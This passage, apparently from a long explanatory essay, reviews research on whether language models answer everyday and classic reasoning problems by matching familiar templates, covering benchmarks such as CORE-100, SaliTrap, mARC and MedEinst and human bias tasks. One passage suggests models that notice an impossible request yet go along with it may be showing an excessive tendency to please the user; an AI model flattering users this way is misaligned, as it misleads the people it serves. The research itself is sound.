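For Qwen3-32B, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash 10 metres away lowers the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400:1 to about 130:1, so the purpose of the trip does affect the model's output. But the model still favours walking, which is the wrong answer, even when the car wash is a kilometre away.

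GPT-OSS-120B favours driving at every distance, but its curve slopes down like the others. It gets the original question right because it has little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift is enough to change its answer to driving. Asking only the original question would not reveal this, and the model would appear to have understood.

This is better evidence of a shortcut than the wrong answers alone. Tversky and Kahneman measured how much Linda resembled a feminist bank teller separately from the error they wanted to explain. Li and colleagues likewise measured each model's tendency to favor walking for short distances on a question where that tendency causes no error. The resulting curve predicted the shape of the curve on the car wash question, where the same tendency leads to wrong answers. The correlations between the two curves ranged from 0.80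 to 0.97.

A similar shape does not by itself make the reasoning bad, though. If the shift were −40, a model could have the same sloping curve and never recommend walking. Something like this happened when the researchers varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase home. The curves again resembled those of a control question, but for four of six models the shift was large enough to give the right answer at every distance. Adding up considerations is a reasonable way to make most decisions. It fails on the car wash question because one consideration should outweigh any amount of the other, and these models give it too little weight.

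The scores also measure a model's leaning before it has written anything, which can differ from its answer in a conversation. In Opper's test, where models had to supply their reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten tries. Accuracy also depends heavily on the wording around the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 20 times out of 20 with a short prompt that gave it a structure for reasoning, but only 0 to 6 times out of 20 when the same structure was part of a longer prompt.

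### Right answers by default

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, often conflicts with an unstated requirement. On the 142 basic questions where the requirement applied, 14 models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The average was only 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash. For the other kinds of requirement, such as that a shop offers the service or that a tool can do the job, the averages were between 81.7% and 93.3%.

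Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. For example, the car wash might be "literally 50 meters" from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away, though the car is equally necessary in all three versions.

These scores don't show whether a model answers "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever it is asked. Either model would get full marks on questions where driving is correct. A question about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card would tell them apart, because only the first model would switch to "walk".

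HOB included rewritten questions without the requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes might have caused the drop. Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions that differ by a very small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the best action, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair was included only if at least four agreed on the answer to each. Ten models then answered every question seven times by choosing between two options.

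For each model, let p_A be the probability that it chooses the action the requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement applies. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the requirement. The selectivity of the model is

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it gets every question of the usual kind right. S is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610 for GPT-5.4, 0.993 − 0.117 = 0.876 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867 for the human raters.

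| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the raters, but its lead is well within the margin of error. The human figure is also a little too high, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. The raters were trained volunteers, which may be one reason they did much better than the 10,000 people in Opper's test.

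All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would rank first on an ordinary test. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually acted as if the requirement still held after the edit removed it, so it ranks fourth by selectivity.

Nobody knows yet why the models do this. They may have learned to prefer the cautious option, since driving to buy a gift card is wasteful but still gets you the gift card. They may also be treating an ordinary question as a trick question, much as they offered clever reinterpretations of the altered riddles when a literal answer would do. The car wash question was already famous when the researchers collected the models' answers in July 2026, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores where the requirement applied. If a model has learned from the internet that questions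 about walking to a car wash have a catch, it is still matching a template, but a different one.

Some models still make the original error. On the questions where something had to be present, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. On one question, about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models correctly answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

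Testing with pairs also shows that some remedies only seem to work. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering, the share of HOB prompts it got right on all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction slightly lowered the model's selectivity. They also asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it applied requirements that were absent about 43% of the time, up from 12%.

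Template matching can also affect grading. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to mark answers and told it which requirement each pair was about. It marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the edit had removed that requirement. It made no such mistakes when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Does the model know the fact it neglects?

A chatbot will probably answer correctly if asked whether a car has to be present at a car wash. If so, the model has the relevant fact but fails to use it. Tang explains errors on BrainBench this way. BrainBench is a set of 100 short questions, on which the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. The eight models averaged 40% on questions of this type, but the set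 has only five. It is also unclear how many times each question was run, because the paper describes ten runs per question but only 300 responses per model, which would be three runs per question.

Translating BrainBench's questions into Chinese lowered average accuracy only from 66.6% to 64.0%. If the models were reproducing answers to particular English sentences, translation should have changed their accuracy much more. The shortcut seems to depend on what the question is about, not just on its exact words.

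Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the idea of neglected knowledge directly. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that suggest a calculation, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

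In many failures, the model identified the problem but continued with the task anyway. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact again, without the original task. All four gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the way a task is set up suppresses knowledge the models already have.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The models had already mentioned the problem in these answers, so it is not surprising that they could mention it again. The researchers did not repeat the harder cases, in which a model never mentioned the problem. For DeepSeek-R1, these made up 59.7% of all requests, compared with 16.1% where it mentioned the problem but still complied. Answers that mention the problem but still comply may not be template matching anyway. They may instead reflect an excessive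 tendency to please the user.

The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers selected SaliTrap's requests to be difficult. They tested each candidate on a strong reasoning model, kept requests it got wrong, and rewrote ones it got right to hide the problem better. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. We can't infer much about other models' general ability from their scores on requests selected this way.

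Models also rank differently on different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, while GPT-5.4 came second to last on CORE-100 but avoided 41.2%. CORE-100 gives a model two options, one of which is right, whereas SaliTrap requires it to reject the request unprompted. A model's rate of template matching is therefore not fixed.

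### Where the description stops working

These results are for earlier models. The commercial models in CORE-100 are versions from July 2026, and the newest ones in SaliTrap are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Neither benchmark covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were the leading public models at the end of the year. Newer generations have improved quickly on some of these questions. On BrainBench, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. But a model could also score higher on questions with a catch by expecting a catch everywhere, so the new models would need to be tested on pairs of questions, one with a catch and one without.

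Research mathematics is the clearest case against the claim that language models always answer by matching familiar templates. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of calculating a number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent increases much faster. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the determinant can be calculated with a number of these operations that is polynomial in the size of the grid, and that the new proofs rule out any such method for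 the permanent.

Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so a model had no usual answer to fall back on. An argument that merely resembled earlier ones would very likely have failed, as people's attempts had for over forty years. Template matching, as defined here, therefore did not produce these proofs.

A model may well find each small step of a long proof by its resemblance to steps in other proofs, as human mathematicians probably do. But the steps also have to fit the problem at hand, and a system that reliably adapts familiar steps to new details is doing what template matching fails to do. This counts as pattern matching only in the sense of the phrase that applies to everything.

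A system can work at length on a theorem and still give a quick, habitual answer to an everyday question, as people do, so the proofs do not show that models reason as carefully about car washes. Premise 1 has to hold only for everyday questions, and the evidence that it does is fairly good for many of the models tested in 2026, especially on questions with a strong cue and something that has to be present.

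It is harder to tell how many answers come from templates, because the template usually gives the right answer. When a model recommends walking to a coffee shop 50 metres away, the recommendation may be based on the purpose of the trip or only on the distance. A count of errors would miss every case where the template gave the right answer.

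## Reasoning problems that mislead people, given to models

People also give stock answers to questions that have changed, and psychologists were studying this long before language models existed. If premise 3 is right and models fail where people fail, the problems psychologists designed to mislead people should mislead models too. Models often do worse on the versions of a problem that people find hard. But they don't always make the same mistakes, and newer models are misled by some of the problems less often than people are.

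### Water jars and mental sets

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. Suppose the jars hold 127, 21 and 3 units and the target is 100. You can fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

People first solved several problems in which they had to measure out an amount by filling the largest jar, then subtracting one of the other jars once and the third jar twice. They then got jars of 49, 23 and 3 units and a target of 20. Many used the same method again (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), although 23 − 3 = 20 would do. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or mental set.

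The long method still produces the right amount of water, so here the habit only wastes effort. Luchins also included a problem that the long method can't solve. With jars of 76, 28 and 3 units and a target of 25, it gives 42, and people have to notice that 28 − 3 = 25. This problem is closer to the car wash question, where the usual answer is wrong. But Luchins created the habit with a few minutes of practice, whereas a model's templates come from its training. The nearest equivalent for a model is to put the practice problems in the prompt.

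Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried this with sums. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the 7s cancel to leave 5 + 9, but 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? has no such shortcut. If solving problems without the shortcut creates a mental set, a model should then take more steps on problems that have one.

The three models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, did not do this. On the problems they solved, they took three steps when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and one step when it did not, whatever problems came before. The paper treats the extra steps as a sign of a mental set, but a simpler explanation is that the models wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them. With six problems per condition, the study is too small to rule out an effect, and it had no human participants.

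### False trails on a quiz show

In one round of the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort a wall of 16 clues, which include deliberate false trails, into four groups of four. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, all gay neighbourhoods. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, gave 494 of these walls to GPT-4. It solved seven at best, while the show's contestants had solved 285.

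To test how much the false trails mattered, the researchers swapped groups between walls, which kept the groups intact but broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. GPT-4 then solved up to 68 walls. It solved up to 471 in a further set with no false trails, built from a database of word meanings, but those walls also required far less knowledge of British culture, so the swapped walls are the better test. Their results suggest that false trails mislead the model, but they can't be its only difficulty, because it still failed on 426 walls with most of the false trails removed.

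The human score is hard to compare with GPT-4's. The contestants are keen quiz players who can try a group and learn immediately whether it is right, whereas GPT-4 had to give all four groups in a single answer. The researchers did not give the swapped walls to people, so we don't know whether false trails are a bigger problem for the model than for a contestant.

### Patients who do not fit the pattern

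A mental set could do more harm in medicine. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a lethargic patient is taking warfarin and aspirin, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain. But the patient has no brain, because of an invented condition called "Nobrain syndrome", so such a bleed is impossible. GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin, citing a possible brain haemorrhage, when the right answer was to ask for more of the patient's history. Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, while the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%.

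This gap closed within a year. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75% on the same questions. Neither its lead over the physicians nor the difference between the physicians and three other reasoning models was statistically significant. The physicians' average is based on only five people, so their true average could be anywhere from about 55% to 75%.

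Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while Claude was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%. They take this as evidence that strong models can avoid a fixation that misleads people. But the comparison is biased against the physicians, because the questions were chosen for the physicians' errors. The physicians would look better on a set of questions that Claude had failed.

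A more informative test would compare Claude's results on these 20 questions with its results on the other 80. If it did worse on the 20, the same features might be misleading both the model and the physicians. The 55% figure is lower than Claude's overall 75%, which is slight evidence of this, but the two figures use different measures.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of cases, much as CORE-100 uses pairs of questions. Each pair has a description of a patient and a version with the key evidence changed so that a different diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 got 54% of the original cases right. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time and gave the new one 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated it 43% of the time.

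These models are about as recent as the ones that matched physicians on mARC, so the kind of question probably matters. A missing brain rules out a brain haemorrhage, while the MedEinst cases depend on finer differences. The researchers deliberately picked originals in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A model that repeats its first diagnosis may therefore have weighed the evidence badly rather than followed a habit. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them, but they did not take the test themselves, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5's 52%. Doctors might make the same mistake.

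### Moses on the Ark

People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark usually know that Noah built it. A common explanation of this "Moses illusion" is partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. The animals, the Ark and a man from the Old Testament all fit the story, so people think of the answer before checking the name.

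If this is right, people should miss an impostor more often when it closely resembles the correct word, and they do. Snoopy is a dog, and people are less likely to object to a question that calls him a cat than to one that calls him a mouse.

This is close to template matching, but it is also a reasonable way to hold a conversation, because people often misspeak. Someone who asks about Moses and the Ark almost certainly means Noah. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) ask whether a chatbot should also let small slips pass, even though this could spread misinformation.

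Hagendorff and colleagues used 50 new illusions to test models on questions they were unlikely to have seen. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. People gave the tempting answer 64% of the time and noticed the mistake 26% of the time. A late version of GPT-3 was similar, with 72% and 18%. Smaller models often gave confused answers that fitted neither category, and ChatGPT-4 noticed the mistake 88% of the time. Among these models, the human-like error became common as they got better at understanding questions, then rarer as they improved further.

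The comparison slightly favours the models. When a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked it separately where the Sagrada Familia is, and did not count the tempting answer as an illusion if it could not answer correctly. They describe no such check for people, so some of the 64% may not have known which city the church is in.

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested whether an early version of ChatGPT was more likely to miss an impostor closely related to the correct word. They told it to answer each question or, if it found an error, to say "wrong". It reported 13% of the closely related impostors and 17% of the less related ones. People also notice less related impostors more often, but ChatGPT's difference was no longer significant when the researchers removed questions that earlier papers had printed as examples.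 The study therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT was matching partially in the way people do, although it missed most of the errors. ChatGPT-3.5 noticed 74% in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the questions and instructions.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses illusion with an old riddle about a surgeon. A father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the model connects the question too quickly with an answer it has learned, as people do in the Moses illusion. But the model's error is worse, because "his mother" makes no sense if his mother is dead, whereas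 "two" is the right answer to the question the speaker probably meant to ask.

### When the subject of a problem changes the answer

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back?

The correct answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D and no 3 would break the rule, and either of these could be one. Most people choose D, but they choose the 3 far more often than the 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

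Now suppose the cards represent people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16", though the logic is the same. This is a content effect, meaning people reason better or worse depending on what the problem is about.

Content also affects how people judge arguments. They are more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, the argument "all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" sounds right but is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The flaw is easier to see with "are professors" in place of "write essays". In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time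 when the conclusion was believable.

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to nearly a thousand people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also included easy questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both people and models did well on these whether or not the premise was true.

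When judging the arguments, both people and models were much more likely to accept believable conclusions. Even among arguments of the same type, people and models tended to get the same ones wrong, and models were less confident on problems that people took longer to answer.

The card task was harder. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six, and people as a group did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance, but only with realistic rules, such as one requiring passengers who travel abroad to have shown a passport. The models were generally more accurate than people. All five did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

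This is good evidence that the same conditions make problems hard for people and for these models, but there is less evidence that they give the same wrong answers. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, like the D and the 3. The models made that mistake less often than people, but more often chose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. This difference is uncertain, because scoring the models' answers another way made some of their errors look more like people's. None of the five was a reasoning model, and all are several years old.

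### Looking for cheats

Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that the rule about drinking is easier because it engages our evolved ability to detect cheats. She argued that we need this ability because cooperation breaks down if people can take a benefit without giving anything in return. When a rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some requirement, the ability leads us to check the people who took the benefit and the people who did not meet the requirement. In the bar, these are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who happen to be the logically correct choices.

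Familiarity with drinking ages does not explain this result on its own, because Cosmides found that people also did well with unfamiliar rules, such as a rule in an imaginary tribe that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. She then reversed the rule, so that a man who has a tattoo eats cassava root. Testing the reversed rule requires checking the man with the tattoo and the man who does not eat cassava. Most people instead checked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, which would catch a cheat who eats cassava without a tattoo but cannot show whether anyone has broken the reversed rule.

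Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people learn from experience how permissions work. Language models seem to offer a way to settle the question, because they did not evolve. If a model is also better at social rules, perhaps learning is enough to explain the effect, without an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may have a more general explanation, since they appear in several kinds of problem and cheat detection applies to only one.

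However, the models learned from text that people wrote. If people do have an evolved ability to detect cheats, it has probably left traces in their stories, arguments and legal disputes, and a model could pick up the pattern from those. We therefore can't infer how people acquired the pattern from the fact that models reproduce it.

The results weaken the argument for an evolved mechanism only a little. They show that a general learning procedure can produce a content effect when it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which no child has. They also don't test Cosmides's more specific prediction, because Lampinen and colleagues compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones, not social exchanges with other realistic rules.

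The reversed cassava rule would be a better test of likeness, because a model that made the same cheat-catching mistake would share a much more distinctive trait with people. To find out where the mistake came from, researchers would still need to change the model's training data, as Lampinen and colleagues propose, and see whether the effect goes away.

### Is the usual choice a mistake?

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing the D and the 3 may not be an error. On their account, people treat the cards as a sample from a larger population and choose the ones that give the most information about whether the rule holds in general. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom causes a rash would examine people who ate it and ask people with a rash what they had eaten. They would not question everyone without a rash, because hardly any of those people will have eaten the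 mushroom.

A simplified version of their calculation shows how this works for the cards. Suppose one card in ten has a D, one in five has a 3, and you think the rule is equally likely to be true or false, where false means that letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule is true, half of the cards with a 3 have a D on the back. If it is false, only a tenth do, so turning over the 3 is quite informative. The 7 never has a D on the back if the rule is true, and has one only a tenth of the time if it is false, so if you turn it over you will usually find no D and learn very little.

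We can measure how useful each card is as

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after turning the card

In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the gains are:

| Card | D | 3 | 7 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The two best cards are the ones people usually choose. This result depends on Ds and 3s being rare. If half the cards had a D and 60% had a 3, the gain would be 0.09 for the 3 and 0.31 for the 7. This makes the account testable, since people should choose the 7 more often when they know that Ds and 3s are common.

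One objection is that Wason asked about the four cards on the table, and for those four the 3 is useless. Oaksford and Chater's account may explain why a sensible person would answer a different question, but it doesn't make that person's answer to Wason's question correct.

If the account is right, a model that chooses the D and the 3 is not necessarily making an error either. But the account does not justify choosing cards like the F, a mistake that Lampinen and colleagues found more often in models than in people. Those cards have the lowest expected gain, so choosing them makes little sense either as logic or as a way to gather information.

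### What a fair comparison requires

People and models should get the same instructions when they are compared. Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to think carefully and check each question for invalid assumptions, and the share of illusions it noticed rose from 18% to 54%. People noticed 26%, but they were not given the same warning, so this does not show that GPT-3 was better. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, find the same fault in creativity research, where studies often give a model help that the human participants never receive. That help might have improved the people's results too. In the paper's own experiments, people and models each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, and could see their earlier ideas.

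For a fair comparison, people and models also need the same amount of practice. GPT-3 detected over 64% of the illusions after ten worked examples, but people were given no examples. Practice before the experiment is harder to see, since Wason's puzzle and its solution may have appeared many times in a model's training data, and a participant may remember the puzzle from a psychology course. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems partly for this reason, but their participants could change their minds after clicking on a card, while the models had to give both cards in one answer.

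A fair comparison also separates competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A person who fails the version with letters and numbers but solves the one set in a bar can work out what would break a rule. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we likewise shouldn't conclude from a few isolated failures that a model lacks an ability. Successes call for the same caution, since a model that solves the original surgeon riddle but fails the altered version may have remembered the answer without working it out.

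This distinction could also become an excuse, because one can blame any failure on performance. To avoid that, researchers can change something that should affect only performance, such as the time available or the reward, and see whether the failure goes away. Lampinen and colleagues offered some participants an extra 50p for solving the card task, which made no significant difference. Participants who took longer were more accurate, but nobody had assigned them to take longer, so they may just have been better at the puzzle.

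## Anchoring, framing and other judgement biases in models

Unlike riddles and card puzzles, many everyday judgements have no right answer. For example, nobody can prove that a company should spend exactly 40% of its advertising budget on social media. Psychologists can still find biases in such judgements by asking a question in two versions that differ only in something irrelevant. If the answers differ systematically, the irrelevant part must be affecting them.

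### One question in two versions

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of anchoring in which the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model chooses a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. In the treatment version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 87%, then makes the same choice. The model answers each version without seeing the other.

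Suppose the model chooses 40% in the control version and 80% in the treatment version. In its simplest form, the score for a high anchor like this one is

score = (treatment answer − control answer) / the larger of the two answers

which here is (80 − 40) / 80 = 0.5. A score of zero means that the extra question made no difference, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the high number. One pair proves little, because almost any added sentence might change an answer, so the researchers average over many pairs.

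A program picked the anchor, 87%, at random, but nothing in the prompt indicates this. If a colleague asked whether you intended to spend more than 87%, you might reasonably infer that someone had been discussing that figure. In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring study, participants saw the number come from a spinning wheel, so they had no reason to think it meant anything.

### Two large surveys

Malberg and colleagues chose 30 biases often discussed in management research. They wrote a pair of templates for each and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 workplace situations, which produced 30,000 pairs of prompts. They then tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. The average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, in which a model answers differently when the prompt presents the same facts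 in a different way.

Most of the scores were in the same direction as human errors, but two were strongly negative on average. Those two tests covered people's tendency to leave things as they are and their tendency to sell investments that have gained while keeping ones that have lost. On both tests, the models tended to choose change.

The survey also compares models by the size of their shifts, ignoring direction. On this measure, a model can look more biased just because its answers are erratic. A program that chose answers at random averaged about zero on each bias, as expected, but it averaged 0.54 once direction was ignored, higher than any of the models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41.

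In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They varied the details and the amount of explanation, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The share of answers that fitted the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small Qwen model. Larger models generally showed less bias, though the gains slowed beyond about 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, but made models more likely to blame people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances.

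This survey has no control version without the cue. It marks each answer as biased or unbiased, so its results depend on the marking, some of which is doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, you meet an electrician and a therapist but don't know which is which. One is in work clothes and the other is smartly dressed. The paper counts it as bias to guess that the smartly dressed person is the therapist, because either could be. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers, the mistake was to ignore the proportions of each. Here the proportions are equal, so the clothes are the only evidence.

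Another example offers either 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, and the survey counts taking the certain 100 as bias. Yet economists have long regarded some caution about risk as rational. Models did particularly badly on the biases these two examples illustrate, perhaps partly because the survey marks sensible answers as errors.

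### Are these the mistakes people make?

Testing models only for human biases can't show whether they go wrong as people do, because it misses the mistakes that people don't usually make.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, did this for seven models from 2023. They used 12 versions of classic problems, including Linda, and asked each one ten times. Converted from their percentages, the results out of 120 answers per model were:

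| Model | Correct | Typical human error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were the typical human error. Claude 2 had the highest proportion, at 15 of 41.

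This proportion depends on how one classifies an answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference, because two doors are left. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer, but its explanation was that the contestant will lose by staying and win by switching, so the outcome is the same either way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use this as an example of an error that is not human-like, because no ordinary misunderstanding leads to that explanation, but a classification based only on the conclusion would have counted it as the human error.

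In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) classified models' choices and estimates instead of their explanations, and got a different result. They asked 12 models 16 questions, 100 times each. All but a few answers from the four most capable models were either rational or typically human.

One question that Bini and colleagues took from Kahneman and Tversky shows how they sorted the answers. In the first case, you receive $1,000, then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000, then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first case and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count this as the human-like answer, and taking the certain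 amount both times as the rational one. They count the other two combinations as "other", so a model that chose at random would give an "other" answer half the time. The rarity of these answers is therefore not just a result of offering few options.

Both studies tested GPT-4, so the age of the models can't fully explain why the results differ. The results probably differ partly because the questions were different and partly because one study judged explanations while the other judged single-letter choices, in which similarity is easier to find.

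### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues also separated questions about preferences, such as the gambles, from questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is. The table shows how many questions of each kind the four most capable models answered in a particular way more than half the time:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
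|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Comparison with older and smaller models suggests that, as models improve, they share more of people's attitudes to risk on preference questions but make fewer human mistakes about probability on belief questions. Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to only one preference question, while Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right.

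With only six preference questions, a difference of one or two is weak evidence, and the models are old. But the same pattern appeared in two more realistic tasks. When forecasting the next values in a random series, smaller models overestimated how long a high or low value would last, as people do, and larger models were more accurate. When deciding how much to invest after seeing a chart of a stock's price, larger models were more swayed by the visually striking parts of the chart, which also sway people.

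A human-like preference is also a different kind of fault from a false belief. Someone who hates losing money may choose inconsistently between the two gambles without being wrong about the odds or the amounts. The belief questions are therefore a clearer test for human-style errors, and the larger models mostly stopped making errors on them.

### Biases that people do not share

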